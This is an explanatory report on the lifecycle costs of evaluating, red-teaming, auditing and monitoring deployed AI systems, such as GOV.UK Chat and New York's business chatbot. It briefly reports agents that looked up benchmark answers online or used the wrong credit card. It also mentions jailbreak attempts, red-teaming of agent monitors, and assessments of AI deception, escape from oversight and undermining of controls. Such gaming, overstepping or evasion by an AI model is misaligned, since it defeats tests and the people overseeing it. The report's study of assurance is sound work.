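# The full lifecycle cost of assuring and monitoring deployed AI systems

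## What counts as the cost of assuring an AI system?

An organisation that uses an AI system pays to build or buy it and to run it. It also pays to find out whether the system works, monitor it in use, repair it when it fails and test it again when something changes. Assurance is all the work done to establish that an AI system is fit for its use and remains so. The lifecycle cost of a system is everything spent on it from design to retirement, including staff time that is not invoiced.

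Assuring an AI system usually involves more than one organisation. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts it to use, often inside a larger system, and outside reviewers may also take part. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after release, from assurance, which also examines how people designed and built the system and continues throughout its life. The cost of assurance therefore includes the auditor's bill and the cost of this additional work.

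### A chatbot from design to retirement

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), deploys GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, tax, visas and other government services. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of the system from October 2025, the software searches about 100,000 government web pages for passages that match a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Anthropic developed the model, Claude, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts it.

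The first prototype of GOV.UK Chat dates from July 2023. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes six criteria the team set for a good answer, including factual accuracy and strict reliance on the retrieved guidance. These criteria allowed the team to do evaluation, which is testing a system against defined tasks or criteria, before release or again later. The team assembled questions with ideal answers and tested changes against them, partly with a model judge, a language model that grades or flags another system's outputs. Content designers and subject experts from GDS and other departments assessed answers by hand. The team also worked with two other government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute (AISI), on red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that the faults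 can be fixed. Legal advisers helped with the guardrails, the filters that block unsuitable questions and check answers before the user sees them.

GDS later rebuilt the prototype as a different kind of application. A planned rebuild is ordinary development, but when a team takes a quicker or cheaper route and puts off dealing with the consequences, engineers call the resulting maintenance work technical debt.

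The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports how much checking was done in two public pilots. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot by hand and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the second. Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response), and the guardrails stopped all of them. Measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS credits partly to its data scientists and partly to better underlying models. The publication doesn't give the hours or costs for any of this work.

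*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) announced the chatbot's official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, all of whom could opt in. After launch, the main task is monitoring, which is any measurement of a system after it goes into use. Software tracks live conversations and flags possible safety or quality problems, which staff then review.

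New York City's chatbot for business owners has gone through the whole lifecycle. The city released it in autumn 2023. In 2024 reporters did part of the evaluation, at no charge to the city, and found advice that would have led owners to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. The city then added disclaimers and improved some of the answers. This was incident response, which means investigating, containing, repairing and reporting a failure. A new mayor announced in January 2026 that the chatbot would be shut down, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of maintenance was unclear.

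Standard descriptions of the AI lifecycle tend to stop before retirement. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. Kim and colleagues give a longer list that starts with the value proposition but also ends with monitoring. Closing a system also takes work. When New York closed its system, it had to direct visitors elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, so its last records could outlive the service by a year.

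### Why one round of testing is not enough

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or code editor to carry out a task over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three things that can vary between identical runs: whether the agent succeeds, the path it takes, and how much computing and money it uses. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which scored 1,140 runs, fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word, even when the agent made the same sequence of tool calls. Failures were concentrated where the agent chose different tools from run to run, and differences in wording alone did not indicate a problem. The agent was correct 90.2% of the time in the more consistent half of the test conditions and 61.2% in the other half.

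Average scores on simpler tasks are steadier. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran every combination of model and prompt five times, and the standard deviation of the scores never exceeded 0.6 percentage points. A deployer may therefore need few repeats to get an average on short exam-style questions, but it has to run a particular kind of claim many times to learn how often an agent mishandles it. Repeats won't reveal that a model is consistently wrong unless somebody checks the answers.

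Even a test that has been repeated many times goes out of date. Drift is a change over time in a system's data, users or surroundings that can worsen its performance. The pages GOV.UK Chat draws on change daily, so an ideal answer written in March may be wrong by June. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of models on 459 scenarios about US food benefits, found lower average scores on questions about recent changes in the law, though not on those about exceptions to the work requirements.

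Users can also behave differently from the people in a trial. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. In a later 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers, use declined over time and differed between sites, which the trial result could not have shown.

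Vendors also replace the model itself. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires and advises customers to test the replacement thoroughly. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the GOV.UK Chat record, from its own platform on 15 June 2026. GDS uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for which AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* gives an end date of 14 October 2026, after which requests fail. GDS says that moving to new models will be part of running the service. Each move requires requalification, which means repeating the tests a system must pass after its model, prompts, tools or data have changed. GDS ran its two pilots over 18 months, and 60 days is too short for a similar exercise.

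A newer model can be worse at the deployer's task, so a deployer cannot assume that a replacement will pass its tests. On the food-benefits test, as of October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.9% and the later Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%. Vals AI tested general-purpose models, so the size of the drop may differ for a chatbot that answers only from vetted pages. Providers can also remove settings. In October 2026 Anthropic removed "temperature", which controls how random the outputs are, from the latest version of its programming interface, so a deployer that relied on it for uniform answers has to find and test another method.

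### What monitoring includes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The guide defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. It defines monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly during that period. This excludes studies of, say, how many firms have adopted AI. The guide derives six categories from 87 papers and three workshops, where participants also named cost as a barrier. The examples below apply these categories to a benefits chatbot.

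| Category | What the deployer measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Scoring a fresh sample of answers against current guidance |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Tracking response times and outages |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Asking users whether an answer helped and whether they opened the linked source |
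| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Counting jailbreak attempts and checking whether any succeeded |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal rules | Checking that personal data stays out of answers and that old records disappear on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Finding out whether some groups of claimants more often miss money due to them |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A wrong answer about eligibility may count under both functionality and compliance, but a cost estimate should include the time spent on it only once. Evaluation and monitoring are also hard to separate. GDS describes its scoring of 1,084 answers as manual evaluation, but the answers came from a live pilot. A pilot is partial operation, so the scoring is monitoring in NIST's sense. Either label is acceptable if it is used consistently in the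 accounts.

### Four ways to divide the cost

Some costs occur once and others recur. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for a care-coordination system, lists integration, configuration and training among the initial costs, and computing, storage, security, maintenance, validation and professional oversight among the recurring ones. Assurance involves both kinds of cost. Assembling the first set of test questions is a one-off cost, while running the tests and keeping the ideal answers up to date are recurring costs for as long as the system is in use.

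Recurring costs may be fixed or may grow with use. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to adopt AI in healthcare, includes both kinds. Its example cloud configuration runs one server 24 hours a day and 30 monitoring jobs a month, however many patients there are. In its example workflow, a radiologist spends about seven minutes on each case, so doubling the cases doubles the review time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns against scaling the fixed part by the number of cases. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month maintaining its tests and alerts, and another 100 hours reviewing 3,000 flagged answers at two minutes each. If the number of flagged answers halves, the total falls from 200 hours to 150, so a manager who also halves the budget will be 50 hours short. The deployer has some choice over which costs are fixed, since reviewing 500 answers a month is a fixed cost, while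 the cost of reviewing 5% of all answers grows with use.

Costs also divide between developer and deployer. Anthropic bears the cost of testing Claude as a model, and GDS bears the cost of testing a chatbot that uses Claude to explain benefits. The developer can be expected to recover its costs through the price, so an estimate that adds them to the deployer's fees counts them twice. When a buyer purchases AI as a service, where the vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis, the buyer still has to check the system. GAO places continuous monitoring within the agency's own oversight of the contractor. The cost of assurance also includes work by third parties, such as the hours AISI staff spend probing GOV.UK Chat, whether or not GDS pays for them.

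The last division separates the cost of assurance from the loss caused by failure. The hours New York's staff spent correcting answers about tips count as assurance because they were incident response. Any penalty on a restaurant owner who followed the advice, or wages that employees lost, would be a loss from failure, and would not appear in the city's accounts because it would fall on other people. If an organisation adds the two together, a neglected system that fails often can look like one whose assurance is well funded.

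### Three levels of recorded cost

The same work can be recorded as an observed count of hours or tasks, as the money value of staff time, or as cash spent. The value of staff time is the hours multiplied by a rate of pay. Cash spent here means money that would have stayed in the budget if nobody had done the work.

*FLARE* shows how to get from the first level to the second. It averages low, middle and high figures of five, seven and nine minutes for the radiologist's review, then multiplies by 0.74 Canadian dollars a minute, which gives 5.18 dollars a case. For the 344 cases in its Heidelberg test group, that comes to about 40 hours, or 1,782 dollars. If the hospital already employs the radiologist and pays no overtime, the figure at the third level is zero.

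An hour spent reviewing a benefits chatbot behaves in the same way. The rates here are invented.

| Who reviews answers for one hour | Work observed | Value of staff time | Extra cash spent by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salaried caseworker, in normal hours | 1 hour | £30 | £0 |
| A contractor who sends an invoice | 1 hour | £50 | £50 |
| An expert lent free by another public body | 1 hour | £45 | £0 |
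| A salaried caseworker who logs no time | Not recorded | Not recorded | £0 |

Three of these reviews were not free, even though the last column shows no cost for them, because the caseworker answered no calls during that hour. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* makes the converse point about savings, that an hour saved may create capacity without reducing a cash budget. The table should leave the gap in the bottom row visible. *The Last Human Gate* argues that missing work must not be silently recorded as zero.

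Published figures often cover only the first level, or don't reach it. GDS's two counts add up to 2,422 answers. The review would have taken about 120 hours at three minutes an answer, or about 400 at ten minutes, and the counts don't show which is closer. Even a paid external review takes staff time that the assurer's invoice would not include. Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 people, for one to two hours each, about two AI systems, which took between 11 and 22 hours of staff time across the two organisations.

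Some of the work never appears in the deployer's accounts because users do it. GOV.UK Chat, for example, encourages users to check the linked pages, and its record lists this under "human review". If half a million people each spent a minute checking, the total would exceed 8,000 hours.

### Counting only the added part

Many of these activities would exist without AI. A government website needs security tests, logs and editors who check its content, whether or not it has a chatbot. An estimate of the cost of assuring the chatbot will be too high if it includes all of that work, and too low if it leaves out everything shared. It should count the difference between what the organisation spends with the AI system and what it would have spent without it.

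For example, GOV.UK Chat's IT Health Check, a general security assessment, included jailbreak tests. An ordinary online service would have needed most of the assessment but not those tests. If the assessment cost £26,000 with them and would have cost £20,000 without, £6,000 of the cost is due to the AI. The supplier may quote a single price, and then somebody has to estimate the split. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, about commercial products with AI features, "at what point is it useful to separate AI from the overall product?", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

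The cost of assuring an AI system depends on what it is compared with. DSIT states that GOV.UK Chat had no comparable predecessor and names search and browsing as the alternatives. If the alternative is a search page, all of the answer review is an added cost, because a search page writes no answers. Call centre supervisors already listen to a sample of calls, so part of the review would replace an existing check if the comparison were with a call centre. Both comparisons are defensible, but they produce different cost figures for the same hours of review, so anyone estimating the cost has to state which one they used.

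Other changes in the organisation can also obscure the difference. *The Last Human Gate* says studies without a suitable comparison should document any simultaneous process redesign, outsourcing, shifts in demand and other automation. If a benefits office introduces a chatbot and a new complaints procedure in the same month and its review hours then rise by a third, it may not be able to tell which change caused the rise. Costs shared by several AI systems can also go uncounted. If ten teams use one logging platform and each counts only what its own system adds, most of the platform's cost is left out of every team's figures.

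## What do evaluation and red-teaming cost?

The published computing costs of putting one AI system through one test range from 12 cents to almost $11,000. People can add much more than that. For some long tasks, paying experts to attempt the same work for comparison would cost over a million dollars. Most of the range comes from five quantities: the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the tokens used per attempt, the cost of grading and the cost of any human baseline. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by them. A human baseline is a record of how people perform on the same tasks. The total is roughly:

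Cost = set-up + human baseline + tasks × attempts per task × (tokens × price per token + other computing + grading)

Set-up and baselines are one-off costs if the tester can reuse them. The rest recurs each time somebody tests a system.

### The price of one attempt

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports these costs for agents. It covers 9 models and 9 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each on average. They used about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per run. Agents use this many because they work in steps, and at each step the software usually resends the record of earlier steps to the model.

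The choice of model can change the price more than a hundredfold. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. An attempt that uses 100,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output would cost $2.63 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.6 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a test of 100 tasks would cost $263 or $1.60. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen since then, though a newer agent may use more tokens.

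The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model, also affects the cost of an evaluation. Princeton University's public *HAL* leaderboard lists two agents with similar scores on Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 web tasks. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, while SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42.3% and cost $171. A deployer who wants to compare three scaffolds with four models each has to pay for twelve evaluations, and some will cost far more than others without producing a better score.

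The $40,000 covers computing but not labour. Before the team built its shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The team also wrote the system that runs attempts on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which Kapoor and colleagues call a significant engineering project. OpenAI and Google donated credits for their models, so the university may have spent less than $40,000 in cash.

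### Grading

A program can grade some tasks almost for free, for instance by checking whether repaired code passes its tests, but other tasks need a judge. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, breaks down the cost of PaperBench. In this benchmark, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a model judge marks the results against 8,316 criteria. The attempts cost about $8,000. Grading them costs $1,320 with a small model, o3-mini, as the judge. With a larger model, o1, grading would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as the attempts.

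OpenAI also built a version of the benchmark that does not run the agent's code. It costs about $4,200 in total, compared with about $9,500 for the full version, but it cannot test whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

Automatic grading can also be wrong. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in 45 papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after the Princeton team corrected grading errors by hand. The run cost $87 in computing, so even a few hours of an expert's time would have cost more.

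For a chatbot that answers questions from the public, human grading can easily be the largest evaluation cost. Suppose a deployer tests 500 questions, each with 4,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the Claude Opus 4.1 prices above, the answers cost about $53. If staff spend six minutes grading each answer and their time is worth $40 an hour, grading costs $2,000, so switching to a cheaper model would reduce the total by less than 3%.

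Someone also has to check how an agent reached its result. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to read the logs from four of their benchmarks. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that had used the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. The team had already paid for those evaluations and had to discard the results.

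### Costs by benchmark

The EvalEval accounting converts published figures into a dollar cost per evaluation, meaning one model or agent going through a whole benchmark. The selection below starts with HELM, a "static" test in which a model answers questions without taking actions. All the others test agents.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
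| SciCode | Solve 338 scientific coding problems | $0.12 to $625 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Complete 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce computations from 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Complete 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
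| GAIA | Answer questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Do seven research engineering tasks | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 papers | About $9,500 |

The HELM range is for models whose makers charged for API access in 2022. The ranges for agents are wide because costs vary with the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens the tester allows.

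Agents in MLE-bench train their own models, so time on graphics processors (GPUs) sets a minimum cost. Each of the 75 competitions takes 24 hours on a GPU, so one evaluation needs 1,800 hours. At $1.50 an hour, that is $2,700, not counting the agent's tokens. The RE-Bench range of $140 to $840 covers only GPU rental, at 56 to 336 hours and $2.50 an hour. It excludes the agent's tokens and the 71 attempts by human experts that make up the baseline.

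### Why repetition multiplies the bill

Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task, but an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The EvalEval accounting cites an agent whose score on a customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

Unlike the first figure, the second (25%) shows that the agent is dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others. If it had a 60% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6 to the power of 8). A deployer that knows which tasks the agent handles poorly can assign them to staff.

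Attempting each task eight times instead of once would raise the cost of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to $76,000. Princeton has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

The number of tasks matters too, because a score on a sample of tasks is only an estimate. For a score p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is:

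√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks and about four times the money. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks. Its top two scores on Princeton's leaderboard are 72% and 68%, a difference of two tasks, and each score has a standard error of over six points.

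Repeating the same tasks reduces this error less than adding new ones does, because part of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. Suppose half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between attempts. Making eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, instead of one, then cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.7. Making one attempt at each of 400 tasks cuts it to 2.4, with half as many attempts in total.

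New tasks add a cost because somebody has to write them and establish the right answers. A deployer should usually spend its money on more tasks if it wants to know how often an agent fails overall, but it has to pay for repeated runs of the same task to learn whether the agent handles it consistently.

### How testers cut the cost

Static tests contain a lot of redundancy. Testing 30 models on HELM cost roughly $100,000. According to the EvalEval accounting, Perlitz and colleagues (2023) found that testers could have used 100 to 200 times less computing and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. This works because the differences between models are often concentrated in a few questions. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cuts a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimates the full score with an error of about 2%.

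Savings on agent tests are much smaller. The best-documented method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. Each remaining task still takes a long series of steps, and its result varies between attempts. At best, this filter would cut the $320,000 bill for eight attempts to about $91,000, more than twice the cost of the original single round. There is no general way to shrink benchmarks in which the agent trains models.

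A ranking is enough for a buyer who only has to choose between agents. A deployer deciding whether to let an agent handle benefit claims also needs to know how often it will mishandle one, and a shortened test can misstate that rate. Suppose a full test has 40 easy tasks, 40 of medium difficulty and 20 hard ones, and an agent passes 39, 22 and 2 of them. Its failure rate is 37%. If the filter keeps only the medium tasks, the failure rate becomes 45%. The shortened test may still rank agents correctly, but neither figure is a good estimate for a deployer whose real claims are mostly easy. The agent fails only about one in 40 easy tasks, and the filter has removed those tasks from the test.

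Methods that estimate the full score partly solve the problem. An error of two percentage points hardly matters for an agent that fails 40% of the time, but it matters a great deal when the deployer needs to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many test cases. If it makes no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the deployer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, the computing would cost about $550 for 300 cases and $5,500 for 3,000. Grading 3,000 cases by hand at six minutes each would take 300 hours, or $12,000 at $40 an hour. The cases also have to resemble the deployer's own work, which those in a public benchmark may not.

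A deployer can save money by ranking the candidates with a short test and running the long test, with its large sample, only on the best one or two. Perlitz and colleagues' Flash-HELM procedure similarly uses cheap tests for every model and expensive ones for the leaders.

Sharing results can also save money, because AI developers, universities, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, and few publish the detailed outputs. In its accounting, the EvalEval Coalition estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined, though the Coalition has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a project for sharing such results. A shared result can be out of date, because some providers replace the model behind a service without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found.

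### Longer tasks and human baselines

As agents improve, evaluators need longer tasks to tell them apart, and longer tasks cost more to build and grade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR has to build new tasks as capabilities advance.

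*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of developing the tasks. That is at least $310 an hour. At that rate, a set of 50 eight-hour tasks would take 800 hours and cost about $250,000. By comparison, GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

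The RE-Bench baseline comes from 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours in all. At $310 an hour, that would cost as much as $176,000, hundreds of times the GPU cost of testing one agent. METR can reuse the baseline for every later agent, but only until the tasks become too easy for them.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two changes that help explain why. METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimating these times is cheaper than paying people to do the tasks, but it makes the results less certain. METR also added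 open-ended tasks that no program can reliably grade. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, none of which they considered useful. Researchers have to spend time grading such tasks for each new model that attempts them.

A deployer can often avoid the cost of measuring a new baseline. If an agent will take over work that staff already do, the organisation may have records of how long each case takes and how often a supervisor corrects the work. These records can serve as the baseline, as long as the agent receives the same mix of cases.

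### Red-teaming

Red-teaming has no fixed list of tasks, so its cost depends mainly on how many people take part and for how long. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Three working weeks are about 120 hours, which would cost about $37,000 in labour at the $310 an hour implied by the baseline estimate, or about $19,000 at half that rate. These figures only illustrate the scale and exclude the time Anthropic's staff spent providing access and fixing the vulnerabilities.

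Evaluations with a wider scope need more kinds of experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the outside assessments the company arranged for GPT-5, which covered the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deception and attempts to escape oversight, laboratory planning, and offensive cybersecurity. A biologist who can judge a laboratory plan is seldom the right person to judge a cyberattack, so each new area tends to require more people as well as more hours.

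How an organisation pays for red-teaming affects the cost it records. Contractors charge for their time whether or not they find anything, while a bounty pays only for findings that the organiser accepts. Suppose 200 people each spend ten hours on a challenge and one of them wins the only prize, $20,000. The organiser's cash cost is $20,000, or $10 for each of the 2,000 hours of work. If every participant submits a report and staff spend half an hour on each, the reports also take 100 hours of staff time. An unclaimed prize costs nothing, but it is weak evidence that a system is secure unless the organiser knows how many skilled people tried.

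Some deployers get part of their red-teaming for free, as the UK government did when users tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during its pilots. However, users who spend a few minutes trying to jailbreak a chatbot don't replace specialists who study it for weeks.

Programs can do some of the attacking. Suppose an automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts that use 5,000 tokens each, or 50 million in total. At 2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.1, this would cost between $750 and $3,750, depending on the split between input and output. That is much less than the cost of three weeks of an expert's time, but people still have to decide which apparent successes are real and which of those matter.

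### Outside audits

An outside audit of an AI developer combines evaluation and red-teaming with interviews and a review of internal documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more of the company and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate" the prices of these audits, "with very high uncertainty".

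| Level | Typical length | Estimated price | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
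| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

At the first level, auditors test one system, mostly through the kind of interface customers use, and rely heavily on the company's statements. At the second, they repeat some of the company's internal tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one in use. The second level costs more because both sides commit more people for longer. The cost of the company's own staff time would be on top of the auditor's fee.

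The two highest levels were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, so the figure of several million dollars a year is a guess about a service nobody could buy. They expect that automation and reuse could lower the price, but that auditors may need more computing as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These contributors are well placed to know the costs, but their employers could benefit if companies come to see these sums as normal.

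These prices are for companies that build the most capable models. Even at the lowest level, which covers a single system, auditors test for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, so the deployer of one chatbot would probably need a smaller review. New York City paid nearly $600,000 for the foundations of its business chatbot, about as much as the upper estimate for one audit at the lowest level. Legally required assessments can differ in scope and price.

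### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These arrangements differ in who pays and how much the assessors can see.

Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards as part of the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area, or at least $200 million a year if spread evenly. These figures are expected investment, and they don't show what any particular assessment costs.

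Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the companies have a commercial relationship apart from the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would rule out direct payment by the audited company at the third assurance level and above.

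On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

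On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of one pilot are public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the six-week project starts in early December and that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for it. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a place to work. Transluce, a nonprofit, therefore bears the labour cost, and OpenAI's accounts will show only part of what the assessment costs.

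Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, or about 3,800 hours. At $310 an hour the labour would be worth about $1.2 million, and at half that rate about $600,000. The higher figure is close to the estimate for a second-level audit, although Apollo Research is studying the narrower question of whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

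More evaluation work doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had broad access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers cannot repeat the work to check those conclusions, however much they spend.

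## What does continuous monitoring cost?

Unlike a one-off evaluation, monitoring costs money for as long as the system is in use. The automated part can be cheap. Anthropic says the later version of its safety classifiers adds about 1% to computation. Human checking usually costs more. If grading each answer costs $5, a weekly check that can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% costs about $100,000 a year.

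### The steps of a monitoring pipeline

A typical monitoring pipeline for a language model has five steps. Software logs what the system does, automatic filters look for obvious problems, a model judge grades some or all of the traffic, people review a sample, and alerts prompt somebody to investigate. For example, a benefits chatbot might give 10,000 answers a day that cost 10 cents each to produce.

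The cost of logging grows with traffic but is small. If a system logs 10,000 answers a day and each record holds 5,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 characters, a year of logs takes up about 73 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Agents produce much longer logs. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about 115,000 tokens. Staff also have to decide what to record, who may read it and when to delete it, but the time this takes hardly depends on the number of answers.

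Automatic filters run on every answer. A filter may search for patterns such as National Insurance numbers, or it may be a small classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared the cost of sorting chatbots' refusals by type. A small classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 refusals and agreed with human labellers about as often as the best large models. GPT-4o, then a leading model, cost about $10 per 1,000. Prices have fallen since, but a 2,000-fold gap explains why designers run small filters before using large models to judge answers.

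The model judge reads the question, the retrieved guidance and the answer, and checks, for instance, whether the guidance supports every claim. Its cost grows with traffic unless the deployer has it check a fixed number of answers.

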